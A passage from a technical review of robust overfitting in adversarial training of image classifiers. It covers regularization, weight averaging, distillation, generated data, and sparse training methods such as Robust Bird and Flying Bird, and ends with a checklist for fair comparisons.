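Early stopping keeps the checkpoint chosen using validation images. Every other method in the table ended training at least 1.9 points behind early stopping. Combining L2, cutout or mixup with early stopping hardly helped, since their best checkpoints were within half a point of plain training's best. Mixup came closest to stopping the decline in robustness, but it raised the error on clean images by about five points. Only training on extra images clearly beat early stopping, and it too needed early stopping to do so.

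The L2 row has two final figures because the preprint is inconsistent. Its main table gives 55.2%, and the fuller table in the appendix gives 51.4%. The appendix lists a difference of 8.8 points, which fits 55.2%, but the text describes L2 as the best explicit penalty, which can be true only if the figure is 51.4%, since L1 reached 53.0%. The conference version by Rice and colleagues doesn't resolve this. It repeats 55.2%, prints 55.2 again where the difference should be, and gives two different values for the best penalty strength. Both figures are much worse than the early stopping result, so the main conclusion holds, but the ranking of L1 and L2 depends on which figure is correct.

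The L2 search was also coarse. Pang and colleagues noted that it covered strengths from 5×10⁻⁴ upwards, mostly in tenfold steps, and found that much smaller changes in weight decay matter. Lower values made the network learn faster but also overfit more.

### The L1 penalty

L1 regularization is the remedy most closely related to sparsity. It adds λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, so each training step moves every weight towards zero by the same amount. L2 instead shrinks each weight by the same fraction. Suppose a weight is 0.001, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradient of the ordinary loss is ignored. An L1 penalty with λ = 5×10⁻⁵ subtracts 0.000005 per step, so the weight reaches zero after 200 steps. L2 weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ removes 0.005% of the weight per step, which leaves it at 0.00099 after 200 steps. L1 therefore tends to eliminate small weights,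 while L2 rarely does.

Rice and colleagues tried four values of λ from 5×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻³. With the two smaller values, the network still clearly overfitted. With the two larger ones, the training and test curves nearly coincided, but only because the network performed much worse on both training and test data. The best setting, 5×10⁻⁵, had a robust error of 48.6% at its best checkpoint and 53.0% at the end of training. The final network was 6.1 points worse than early stopping. The best checkpoint was 1.9 points worse than the best one from plain training, although it classified clean images better.

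This result casts doubt on the idea that pushing weights to zero cures robust overfitting, but it is a poor test of sparse training. Rice and colleagues did not report how many weights reached zero. Unlike a mask, L1 also shrinks the large weights that the network relies on.

Singla and colleagues later tested a different remedy, with mixed results. They replaced ReLU, the usual activation function, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, with a smooth alternative called SiLU. On CIFAR-10, the SiLU network's robust accuracy fell by only 0.5 points after its peak, compared with 1.8 for ReLU. But SiLU's peak was lower, at 49.41% against 51.06%, and its final accuracy was also slightly lower. On CIFAR-100, SiLU's peak was within 0.1 points of ReLU's, and its final accuracy was much higher, at 24.29% against 18.81%.

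### Wider networks

A natural explanation for robust overfitting is that the network has too many weights, and the surplus lets it memorize attacked training images. If so, larger networks should overfit more, and removing weights should help. Rice and colleagues tested the first prediction by training Wide ResNets of the same depth with width factors from 1 to 20. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so going from width 10 to width 20 gives about four times as many.

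Every width showed a gap between the best and the final checkpoint. But the widest network was the most robust at both.

| Width factor | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

Quadrupling the number of weights reduced the best error by 1.4 points and the final error by 2.6, so the rise from best to final became slightly smaller. The best checkpoint kept improving as width increased, which agrees with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training needs capacity. Excess weights therefore cannot fully explain robust overfitting, at least in networks of this size.

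Among narrower networks, the final robust error first fell with width, then rose, and fell again from about width 5 onwards. This pattern, called double descent, was already known from ordinary training. Where the error rose, extra weights made the final network worse, as the simple explanation predicts. The pattern may depend on the activation function, since Singla and colleagues found no double descent with SiLU.

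Rice and colleagues concluded that training longer and adding weights have separate effects, even though both can be seen as making a model more complex. Longer training hurt robust test accuracy at every width, while extra width mostly improved it. The experiment leaves open how sparsity affects robust overfitting, because it changed the number of channels and never the share of weights in use. A wide network at 90% sparsity can keep all its channels and lose only connections between them, so it may not behave like a narrow dense network with the same number of weights.

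## Weight averaging, smoothing and more data for dense networks, 2020 to 2026

Early stopping keeps the most robust checkpoint from a training run but does not make that checkpoint more robust. From 2020 onwards, researchers raised the peak robustness of dense networks by averaging the weights over many training steps, softening the labels, perturbing the weights as well as the images, and training on millions of generated images. A well-tuned dense baseline uses at least early stopping, weight averaging and a sensible weight decay, which add little computation. If a sparse network beats a dense one trained without these measures, the dense network's poor training may explain the result.

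### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights. Training goes on exactly as before, and the copy only records a running average, which researchers then test in place of the trained network. There are two common rules. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) gives every snapshot the same share:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}} + \theta}{n+1}$$

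Here θ stands for the current weights and n for the number of snapshots already in the average. Practitioners usually add one snapshot per epoch, from a starting epoch that they choose. The exponential moving average (EMA) updates at every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate τ is just below 1, often 0.999. Suppose a weight is 0.50, 0.70 and 0.60 after three successive updates. SWA averages these values to 0.60, while an EMA with τ = 0.9 that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.52 and then to 0.528. SWA weights all snapshots equally, whereas in an EMA the share of each old value shrinks at every update. Some papers call both methods SWA.

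SWA was developed for ordinary, non-adversarial training. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes SWA's predecessor, which cycles the learning rate during the last fifth of training, saves the network at each minimum, and combines the saved networks' predictions. SWA averages their weights instead, so only one network has to run at test time.

This matters more in adversarial training, where each extra network takes a lot of computation to train. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, also pointed out that attacks on the individual members of an ensemble are too weak against the whole, while attacks on the whole weaken the members. Hwang and colleagues averaged the weights along a single training run and reported more robust networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

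In the same autumn, Gowal, Qin and colleagues published a larger study of training settings, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). They found that weight averaging improves robustness and makes the result less sensitive to when training stops. Their largest network reached 57.14% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

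Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that weight averaging does not eliminate robust overfitting. They trained WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 36 million weights, for 400 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through. An exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights with τ = 0.999 made the network more robust, but the averaged network's robust accuracy also declined after the learning rate cut.

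This follows from how quickly old weights fade from the EMA. With a batch size of 512, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 98 steps, so the share of any old set of weights halves roughly every seven epochs. Training continued for about 133 epochs after the cut, and by the end, weights from before the cut made up about two millionths of the average. The strong networks from just after the cut also contributed almost nothing. The average was therefore made up almost entirely of later networks, so it overfits if they all do.

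Rebuffi and colleagues therefore asked how averaging would perform if the recent networks did not deteriorate. They suspected that averaging works like an ensemble, which gains most from members that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They tested this with mixup, which prevents the late decline in robust accuracy but lowers its peak. Without averaging, mixup's best checkpoint was worse than that of the usual augmentation (random padding and cropping), but with averaging, mixup's robust accuracy rose throughout training and finished higher.

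CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch of another, prevented the decline in robust accuracy without lowering its peak. With weight averaging, it beat the usual augmentation by 3.06 points on WRN-28-10, compared with 0.91 for mixup. The best network in the study reached 60.07%, almost three points above the record set by Gowal and colleagues. Rice and colleagues had found such augmentations no better than early stopping, and Rebuffi and colleagues found much the same without weight averaging.

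### Softening the labels

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined SWA with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions as well as from the labels. Tianlong Chen and Zhenyu Zhang also led the 2022 sparsity paper, which later added both techniques to a variant of Flying Bird. They suspected that adversarially trained networks fit the attacks from early in training too closely, and that softer targets would prevent this. Their loss has three parts:

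$$(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KD}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f_r(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KD}\big(f(x+\delta),\,f_s(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label y. KD measures how far the network's probabilities are from a teacher's. One teacher, f_r, has the same architecture and was already trained adversarially, so distilling from it is self-distillation. The other, f_s, was trained in the ordinary way.

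For example, suppose the robust teacher assigns an attacked photograph of a cat probabilities of 60% for cat, 30% for dog and 10% for everything else. With equal weight on the teacher and the label, and no second teacher, the network's target becomes 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% other. Raising its confidence in "cat" above 80% then no longer lowers the loss.

Chen and colleagues reported gains of 3.72 to 6.68 points in standard accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy across their experiments. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, reran the recipe on a ResNet-18 variant and tested it with AutoAttack. Each cell in the table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the final one.

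| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 47.35 / 41.42 | 24.79 / 19.75 | 47.83 / 39.77 |
| Self-distillation, fixed settings | 48.76 / 46.33 | 25.77 / 23.58 | – |
| Self-distillation, tuned settings | 49.05 / 48.80 | 26.36 / 26.24 | – |
| Both teachers and SWA, fixed settings | 49.98 / 49.89 | – | 47.88 / 46.46 |
| Both teachers and SWA, tuned settings | 50.03 / 50.05 | – | 50.58 / 50.09 |

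On CIFAR-10, the full recipe with fixed settings improved robust accuracy by 8.5 points at the final checkpoint but by only 2.6 at the best one. Early stopping would also have preserved about two-thirds of the gain at the final checkpoint. On SVHN, the recipe barely changed the best checkpoint's robust accuracy, but it cut the late decline from 8.06 points to 1.42. The recipe also had higher standard accuracy than early stopping on CIFAR-10 (85.06% against 82.67% at the best checkpoints).

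The recipe also requires a separate adversarial training run for the robust teacher, which roughly doubles the computation before counting the ordinary teacher. A method promoted for its low computation has to be compared with this version of the dense network on computation as well as accuracy.

Dong and colleagues proposed an explanation for why soft labels help. An attack can make an image more ambiguous, but training still uses the original label. Suppose an attacked image of a cat now looks like a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. If every training image shifts this way, labelling them all with full certainty is equivalent to mislabelling one in ten. Networks that memorize wrong labels generalize worse, and Dong and colleagues argue that this happens late in adversarial training.

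To test the idea, they perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an already robust network, and then trained a new network on the fixed set without further attacks. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Much larger random noise caused no overfitting. The experiment supports the claim that mismatched labels can cause overfitting by themselves, though the mismatch should be smaller at the usual limit of 8/255.

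They also trained networks for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. The robust test error of WRN-28-5, a Wide ResNet half as wide as WRN-28-10, rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. So the amount of robust overfitting in an experiment depends partly on when the researchers stop training.

The tuned rows in the table follow from this account. Distillation has two settings, the weight on the teacher and a temperature that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities. Dong and colleagues chose the pair that best fitted attacked validation images. For CIFAR-10 they chose a weight of 0.8 and a temperature of 1.47, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.5 and 2. Tuning cut the late decline under self-distillation from 2.43 points to 0.25 without weight averaging.

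*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reported its best results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet by combining its label correction with weight averaging and weight perturbation. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that students overfitted badly when a robust teacher gave overconfident labels, and that weighting the training images individually greatly reduced the problem.

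### When averaging starts and how fast it decays

The SWA in the table began at epoch 80 of 160, when the learning rate first dropped. It presumably weighted every snapshot equally, as SWA usually does. Dong and colleagues then switched to an EMA with τ = 0.999, following Rebuffi and colleagues, and kept the two teachers with their fixed settings.

| Averaging | Starts at epoch | Best | Final | Decline |
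|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWA | 80 | 49.98 | 49.89 | 0.09 |
| EMA, τ = 0.999 | 80 | 49.00 | 48.04 | 0.96 |
| EMA, τ = 0.999 | 0 | 49.01 | 48.01 | 1.00 |

They concluded that the benefit may depend strongly on both the starting epoch and the decay rate. Their figures support only the dependence on decay rate, since the EMA did equally well from either start. This is expected, because by the end of training an EMA has lost all trace of the first 80 epochs. The starting epoch should matter much more for SWA, where a weak early snapshot keeps its full weight in the average. Starting at the first drop in the learning rate leaves out the weaker networks before it and keeps the strong ones just after it.

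Because the averaging rule alone shifted the results by one or two points, "with weight averaging" is not a precise description of a baseline.

### Perturbing the weights and tuning their decay

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, is another way to smooth the weights. Small changes to a network's weights can raise its loss sharply, and networks in such steep places tend to generalize worse than networks in flat ones. Weight averaging tends to find flatter places as a side effect. Weight perturbation seeks them directly, by adding a second attacker to the training objective:

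$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{v \in V}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta + v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The new term v is a change to the weights. The set V limits the size of v in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights.

Each training step begins with the usual PGD attack on the images. The method then takes a step in the weights that increases the loss on these attacked images, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies the update to the original weights. With ten-step PGD, this takes 12 forward and backward passes instead of 11, which adds about 9% more computation, much less than training a teacher would add.

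Weight perturbation reduces robust overfitting but doesn't remove it, so early stopping still helps. The published result for weight perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 56.17% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with WRN-34-10. The early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% with WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide.

Weight decay can matter as much as any of these techniques. Increasing it gained about three and a half points under AutoAttack in tests by Pang and colleagues, more than two teachers and SWA added to the best checkpoint in the table above. In the earlier methods they surveyed, weight decay ranged from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ and training lasted from 76 to 300 epochs. As a result, many published comparisons between methods also reflected differences in these settings.

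### Millions of generated images

A common explanation of robust overfitting is that 50,000 training images are too few to learn robustness from. Results with extra real images support this. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images with machine-assigned labels, robust overfitting disappeared from their training curves, and weight averaging still improved the result.

Generative models can make extra training images without an outside dataset. A diffusion model, for example, can learn from CIFAR-10's own training images to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in steps. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used such pictures to reach 64.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about seven points above the previous record without outside data.

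In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023; not the Wang and colleagues who pruned robust networks in 2020) used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of generated images. They trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss and an EMA. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Accuracy at best epoch | Accuracy at final epoch | Decline |
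|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 |

Without generated images, the network lost nine points of robust test accuracy despite weight averaging, and its robust accuracy ended nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. With half a million or more generated images, the decline was too small to distinguish from noise. The best checkpoint also improved by eight to ten points, so the extra images did much more than prevent the decline.

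Every row used the same number of training steps. An epoch always had 50,000 images, and in the standard setup 15,000 of them were real and 35,000 generated. With a million generated images, the network trained on each one about 14 times in 400 epochs, and on each real image about 120 times instead of the 400 it would have without generated data. With 50,000 generated images, it trained on each one about 280 times, which gave it many chances to memorize them. This fits the table, where robust overfitting gradually disappears from top to bottom.

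More data also changed the effect of longer training. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%, leaving almost no overfitting for early stopping to prevent.

Image quality also matters. When Wang and colleagues used only five denoising steps in the diffusion model, its images were much further from real ones by the usual statistical measure, and robust accuracy was 57.78%. Twenty steps raised it to 63.35%. CutMix had worked well with weight averaging alone, but with a million generated images it gave 62.81%, slightly worse than plain cropping and flipping. Remedies for robust overfitting overlap, so one that helps on 50,000 images may add nothing on a million.

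### The strongest dense networks

The next table lists AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 that Wang and colleagues collected from the literature, followed by two of their own. All use the limit of 8/255 per pixel, and none use outside images.

| Training | Network | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | WRN-34-20 | None | 85.34 | 53.42 |
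| Tuned settings (Pang and colleagues) | WRN-34-20 | None | 86.43 | 54.39 |
| Weight perturbation (Wu, Xia and Wang) | WRN-34-10 | None | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| Averaging, larger network (Gowal and colleagues) | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Averaging and generated images (Rebuffi and colleagues) | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Better generated images (Wang and colleagues) | WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
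| Better generated images (Wang and colleagues) | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The networks differ in size and training length, so the table is not a fair ranking of the techniques. It does show how much dense networks improved in three years. The last row was the top result on RobustBench for this setting when Wang and colleagues published it in 2023, ahead even of networks trained on outside images. The best dense result in 2026 is at least that high, unless a stronger attack has since lowered the 2023 figure.

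WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights. Wang and colleagues trained it for 2,000 epochs on eight A100 GPUs, with four generated images for every real one. They used the TRADES loss, an EMA with τ = 0.995, weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, slightly softened labels and a learning rate that changed smoothly rather than in abrupt drops. The dense ResNet-18 in the 2022 sparsity paper has about 11 million weights, was trained for 200 epochs on real images and scored 47.41%. That ResNet-18 is a reasonable baseline for testing whether a remedy works, but beating it doesn't bring a method close to the strongest dense networks.

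### A checklist for testing a remedy

Each of these choices can change robust accuracy by a percentage point or more, so a fair test of sparsity or any other remedy needs to control for them.

1. Use the same architecture for both networks, including width and activation function. With a million generated images and the same training schedule, Wang and colleagues gained 2.2 points just by moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. Singla and colleagues found that the activation function changes the robust generalization gap.

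2. Choose each network's checkpoint on validation images and report the final one as well. Rebuffi and colleagues held back 1,024 images for this. Each network needs its own choice, because the peak can come at epoch 91 in one run and epoch 394 in another.

3. Average the weights of both networks, and state the rule, starting epoch and decay rate. If the average is what the researchers will test, they should also choose the checkpoint by the average's validation accuracy.

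4. Tune weight decay separately for each network. The best value for a dense network need not suit one with a tenth of the weights, and using the dense value for both could handicap the sparse one. Tuning only the new method handicaps the baseline.

5. Test both checkpoints with AutoAttack. The plain ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained lost 7.64 points from best to final under 1,000-step PGD, 5.93 under AutoAttack and 4.13 under RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted label. A reduction in robust overfitting measured with one attack can't be compared with one measured with another.

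6. Train several networks from different random seeds. Wang and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 five times with a million generated images and found a standard deviation of 0.12 points in robust accuracy. At that spread, two single runs can easily differ by 0.3 points through chance alone. Smaller networks trained on less data may vary more, so a lead of half a point from one run each is weak evidence.

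## Static and dynamic sparse adversarial training, 2022

In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen and colleagues reported results at both the best and the final checkpoint for nine ways of making a network sparse. Earlier comparisons of sparse robust networks had not reported both. Chen and colleagues proposed three of the nine methods themselves. Robust Bird keeps one mask throughout adversarial training, Flying Bird changes the mask during training, and Flying Bird+ also changes the number of connections.

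The experiments used ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each adversarial run lasted 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, and the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, as in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Most networks were 80% or 90% sparse. The main comparisons used no weight averaging or extra images.

The main example in the abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper is ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity reduced the robust generalization gap by 34.44 percentage points and robust overfitting by 4.02 percentage points. The dense network had a gap of 54.56 points, and its robust accuracy fell 7.31 points from its peak. With Flying Bird+, the gap was 20.12 points and the fall was 3.29.

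### Robust Bird

Robust Bird builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network when trained on their own. The usual way to find such a "winning ticket" is to train the whole network and then prune it. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) summarizes a shortcut that Haoran You and colleagues found in 2020. They trained the dense network for a few epochs, tracking which weights pruning would keep, and stopped once this set, called the mask, had stopped changing much.

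Robust Bird applies the shortcut to adversarial training:

1. Save the random starting weights of a dense network.
2. Train the dense network for one epoch in the ordinary way, on clean images.
3. Write down the mask that would keep the largest weights at the target sparsity.
4. Measure the Hamming distance between this mask and the previous epoch's, which is the number of positions where they differ, and add it to a queue of recent distances.
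5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every distance in the queue is below 0.1.
6. Reset the weights to their saved starting values, apply the latest mask, and train the sparse network adversarially for 200 epochs.

The adversarial stage keeps the mask from the first stage but resets the weights to their original random values, so ordinary training affects the result only through the choice of connections.

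The distance threshold of 0.1 must refer to a share of the mask's entries, since a raw count would be a whole number. Suppose a layer has ten possible connections and its mask changes from 0100100010 to 0100100001 from one epoch to the next. Replacing that one connection changes two of the ten entries, so the distance is 0.2. Replacing a share r of the active connections at sparsity s gives a distance of 2r(1 − s). If the distance counts all the weights in the network, a value of 0.1 means that a quarter of the active connections changed at 80% sparsity, and half of them at 90%. At 95%, the threshold is too loose to show much, because even two unrelated random masks would differ in only about 9.5% of their entries. A threshold that shrank with the number of active connections would be a stricter check that the mask had settled.

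Chen and colleagues described the search as taking a few epochs, but their operation counts imply 50. Subtracting the adversarial stage from Robust Bird's total leaves the number of operations in 50 epochs of ordinary dense training, for both architectures on both CIFAR datasets. The command published with their code sets the first stage to 200 epochs, presumably as an upper limit. Even 50 epochs of ordinary training take only about as many operations as four and a half adversarial epochs.

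A mask from ordinary training works in Robust Bird, whose weights go through 200 epochs of adversarial training after the mask is chosen. Sehwag and colleagues had pruned an ordinarily trained network but kept its old weights, so the mask had to supply all the robustness. Their network became robust only when adversarial examples guided the choice of mask.

Chen and colleagues used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to compare masks drawn from ordinary training, PGD training and a faster form of adversarial training with a single attack step. They then trained all three sparse networks with PGD.

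| Mask drawn from | 90% sparsity, best / final | 95% sparsity, best / final |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.83 / 23.40 | 24.77 / 24.12 |
| PGD training | 25.34 / 22.96 | 24.44 / 23.77 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 25.15 / 22.88 | 23.50 / 22.46 |

They attributed the result to the speed of ordinary training, which raises accuracy much faster in the first epochs, so a mask drawn early reflects a network that has already learned more. The lead over PGD masks is at most half a point, so the safer reading is that choosing the mask didn't require adversarial examples, and leaving them out saves computation.

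*Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) prunes transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It chooses the mask during adversarial training and removes whole attention heads and neurons instead of single weights. It compares masks every 0.05 epochs and ends the search once the distance between them has stayed below a threshold five times in a row.

Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets*, went further and chose the mask before training the network at all. They looked for a sparse network that would learn in the same way as the dense one. For a fully connected network trained on a squared-error loss with very small steps, they showed that the outputs on clean images X change according to

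$$\frac{df_t}{dt}(X) = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,\Theta_t(X,\tilde X_t)\,\big(f_t(\tilde X_t)-Y\big)$$

Here X̃ₜ are the attacked images at time t, Y the labels, N the number of images and η the learning rate. Θₜ, which they called the mixed tangent kernel, measures how much an update computed on the attacked images changes the outputs on the clean ones. Two networks that start with the same outputs on attacked images and the same kernel should therefore follow similar paths. Shi and colleagues searched for the mask m that minimizes both differences at the start:

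$$\min_m\; \frac{1}{N}\big\|f_{\theta_0}(\tilde X_0)-f_{m\odot\theta_0}(\tilde X^s_0)\big\|^2+\frac{\gamma^2}{N^2}\big\|\Theta_0(X,\tilde X_0)-\Theta^s_0(X,\tilde X^s_0)\big\|_F^2$$

The superscript s marks the sparse network's versions, and γ sets the balance between the two terms. They reported that networks with such masks performed about as well as dense adversarially trained networks. Copying the dense network is an odd goal for reducing robust overfitting, though, because a sparse network that followed it closely would presumably overfit too.

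### Flying Bird

Flying Bird never trains a dense network. It first sets how many connections each layer may keep, using the "ideal gas quotas" (IGQ) that Vysogorets and Kempe proposed in *Connectivity Matters* (2021). They derived the quotas from an analogy with gas pressure in connected cylinders, and computing them for a given network and target sparsity requires no training. Flying Bird then picks connections at random within each layer's quota and starts adversarial training.

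Every 2,000 training steps, the dynamic method applies the RigL update of Evci and colleagues, which removes the smallest active weights and adds the same number of connections where the gradient is largest. The gradients come from attacked images, so the attacks influence which connections the network adds.

The share of active connections replaced at step t follows a cosine curve, for which Evci and colleagues give the formula

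$$k(t) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\mathrm{end}}}\right)$$

with α the starting share and T_end the step at which replacement stops. Flying Bird starts at 50%, compared with RigL's 30%, and updates a twentieth as often. With 45,000 training images, an epoch has 352 steps, so a full run has 35 updates, one every five to six epochs. If the curve reaches zero at the end of training, the share is 43% at epoch 50, 25% at epoch 100 and 7% at epoch 150. Flying Bird is thus still rewiring a quarter of the network per update when the learning rate first drops, which is when robust overfitting usually sets in.

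Suppose a layer has 40 possible connections and 90% sparsity, so four are active. Early in training, an update replaces 50% of the active connections, so it removes two and adds two.

| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | What happens | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.02 | Stays | 0.42 |
| 11 | −0.31 | −0.05 | Stays | −0.31 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.21 | Removed, then added again | 0.00 |
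| 29 | −0.02 | 0.01 | Removed | – |
| 8 | – | −0.35 | Added | 0.00 |
| 22 | – | 0.14 | Stays off | – |
| The other 34 | – | Smaller than 0.14 | Stay off | – |

The update removes connections 17 and 29 because their weights are the smallest. RigL can then add any connection outside the remaining active set, including the two just removed. Connection 8 has the largest gradient and connection 17 has the second largest, so RigL adds both with their weights set to zero. The update nominally replaces half the active connections but changes only one. Evci and colleagues also tried starting new weights at random values or slightly along the gradient, and neither did better than starting at zero.

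The new weights have 2,000 steps to grow before the next removal. Chen and colleagues took some of their settings from *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?* (2021), in which Liu, Yin and colleagues explained why this interval matters. They argued that a moving mask helps because the network tries many more connections over time than it has at any moment, and they measured this as the share of all weights that had been active at least once. But new weights start at zero, so the next update removes them for being among the smallest unless they have had time to grow.

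Liu and colleagues tested this in ordinary training by varying the interval, using the random regrowth of Mocanu and colleagues. Accuracy rose as they shortened the interval, then dropped sharply. With intervals of 10 or 30 steps, their fully connected network and ResNet-34 activated every possible connection at some point in training, but still did much worse than networks with a fixed mask. For longer training runs, they settled on intervals between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, depending on the network.

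### Flying Bird+

Flying Bird keeps its sparsity fixed. Flying Bird+ removes the same share k at each update by default, but adjusts removal and growth separately based on two measurements it takes during training.

Flying Bird+ uses two measurements to adjust how many connections it removes and adds. The first is the robust generalization gap, measured here between training and validation images. If the gap has risen in enough recent epochs, Flying Bird+ raises the share of connections it removes to (1 + δ_p)k, on the assumption that the network has too many. The second is the robust loss on validation images. If this loss keeps rising, Flying Bird+ raises the share it adds to (1 + δ_g)k, on the assumption that the network has too little capacity.

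Robust overfitting triggers both the pruning and growth rules of Flying Bird+ at once. In Rice and colleagues' training logs, robust test loss rose after the peak while the gap between training and test accuracy widened. When both rules apply, the network shrinks if δ_p is larger than δ_g and grows if it is smaller. Chen and colleagues set δ_p to eight times δ_g, so Flying Bird+ mostly prunes further once overfitting begins.

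The paper gives δ_p and δ_g as 0.4% and 0.05%, but the percent signs are probably a mistake. In a layer with 100,000 active connections and k = 50%, Flying Bird would remove 50,000 connections and add 50,000. With both rules triggered, Flying Bird+ would remove 50,200 and add 50,025, a net loss of 175. Even if only the pruning rule fired at all 35 updates, with k held at 50%, the network would lose about 7% of its connections. Yet the ResNet-18 that started at 90% sparsity ends up needing 22.45 billion operations per image with Flying Bird+, against 47.51 billion with Flying Bird. With δ_p = 0.4 and δ_g = 0.05, the same update would remove 70,000 connections and add 52,500, leaving 82,500, and a series of such updates could roughly halve the network.

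A Flying Bird+ network labelled "90%" is therefore sparser than 90% when training ends, and the label gives only its starting point.

### Ranking the sparse methods

The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity. The first row is a narrower dense network with as many weights as the sparse networks, included as a check.

| Method | How it chooses the connections | Best | Final | Decline |
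|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network | Uses all of them | 46.81 | 45.48 | 1.33 |
| Random pruning | At random | 47.09 | 44.97 | 2.12 |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | Largest weights after full dense training | 49.31 | 46.11 | 3.20 |
| GraSP | Preserves gradient flow at the start | 48.56 | 46.80 | 1.76 |
| SNIP | Largest effect on the loss at the start | 49.49 | 47.85 | 1.64 |
| SynFlow | Strongest paths through the network | 50.08 | 48.02 | 2.06 |
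| IGQ | At random, within layer quotas | 49.74 | 48.05 | 1.69 |
| Robust Bird | Largest weights after brief ordinary training | 49.09 | 46.56 | 2.53 |
| Flying Bird | Moves during training, from an IGQ start | 50.97 | 48.10 | 2.87 |
| Flying Bird+ | As Flying Bird, with changing sparsity | 50.88 | 49.27 | 1.61 |

Flying Bird reaches the highest peak robust accuracy, and Flying Bird+ has the highest robust accuracy at the final checkpoint. The small dense network loses the least after its peak, but mainly because its peak is so low.

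At 90% sparsity, one-shot magnitude pruning is ahead of Robust Bird at the best checkpoint and slightly ahead in standard accuracy, although Robust Bird's inventors wrote that it has clear advantages over one-shot pruning on every measure. SNIP, SynFlow and IGQ, which choose their masks without first training a network, all beat Robust Bird at both checkpoints. Robust Bird has the narrowest robust generalization gap among the static sparse methods at 80% sparsity, but at 90% its gap is 16.62 points, compared with 14.68 for SynFlow and 15.95 for IGQ.

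At 80% sparsity, Flying Bird has higher robust accuracy than SNIP, IGQ and SynFlow at the best checkpoint, with 51.62%, but lower at the final checkpoint, with 46.37% against 46.44%, 46.74% and 46.91% respectively. This is an exception to the claim that Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ lead at both checkpoints.

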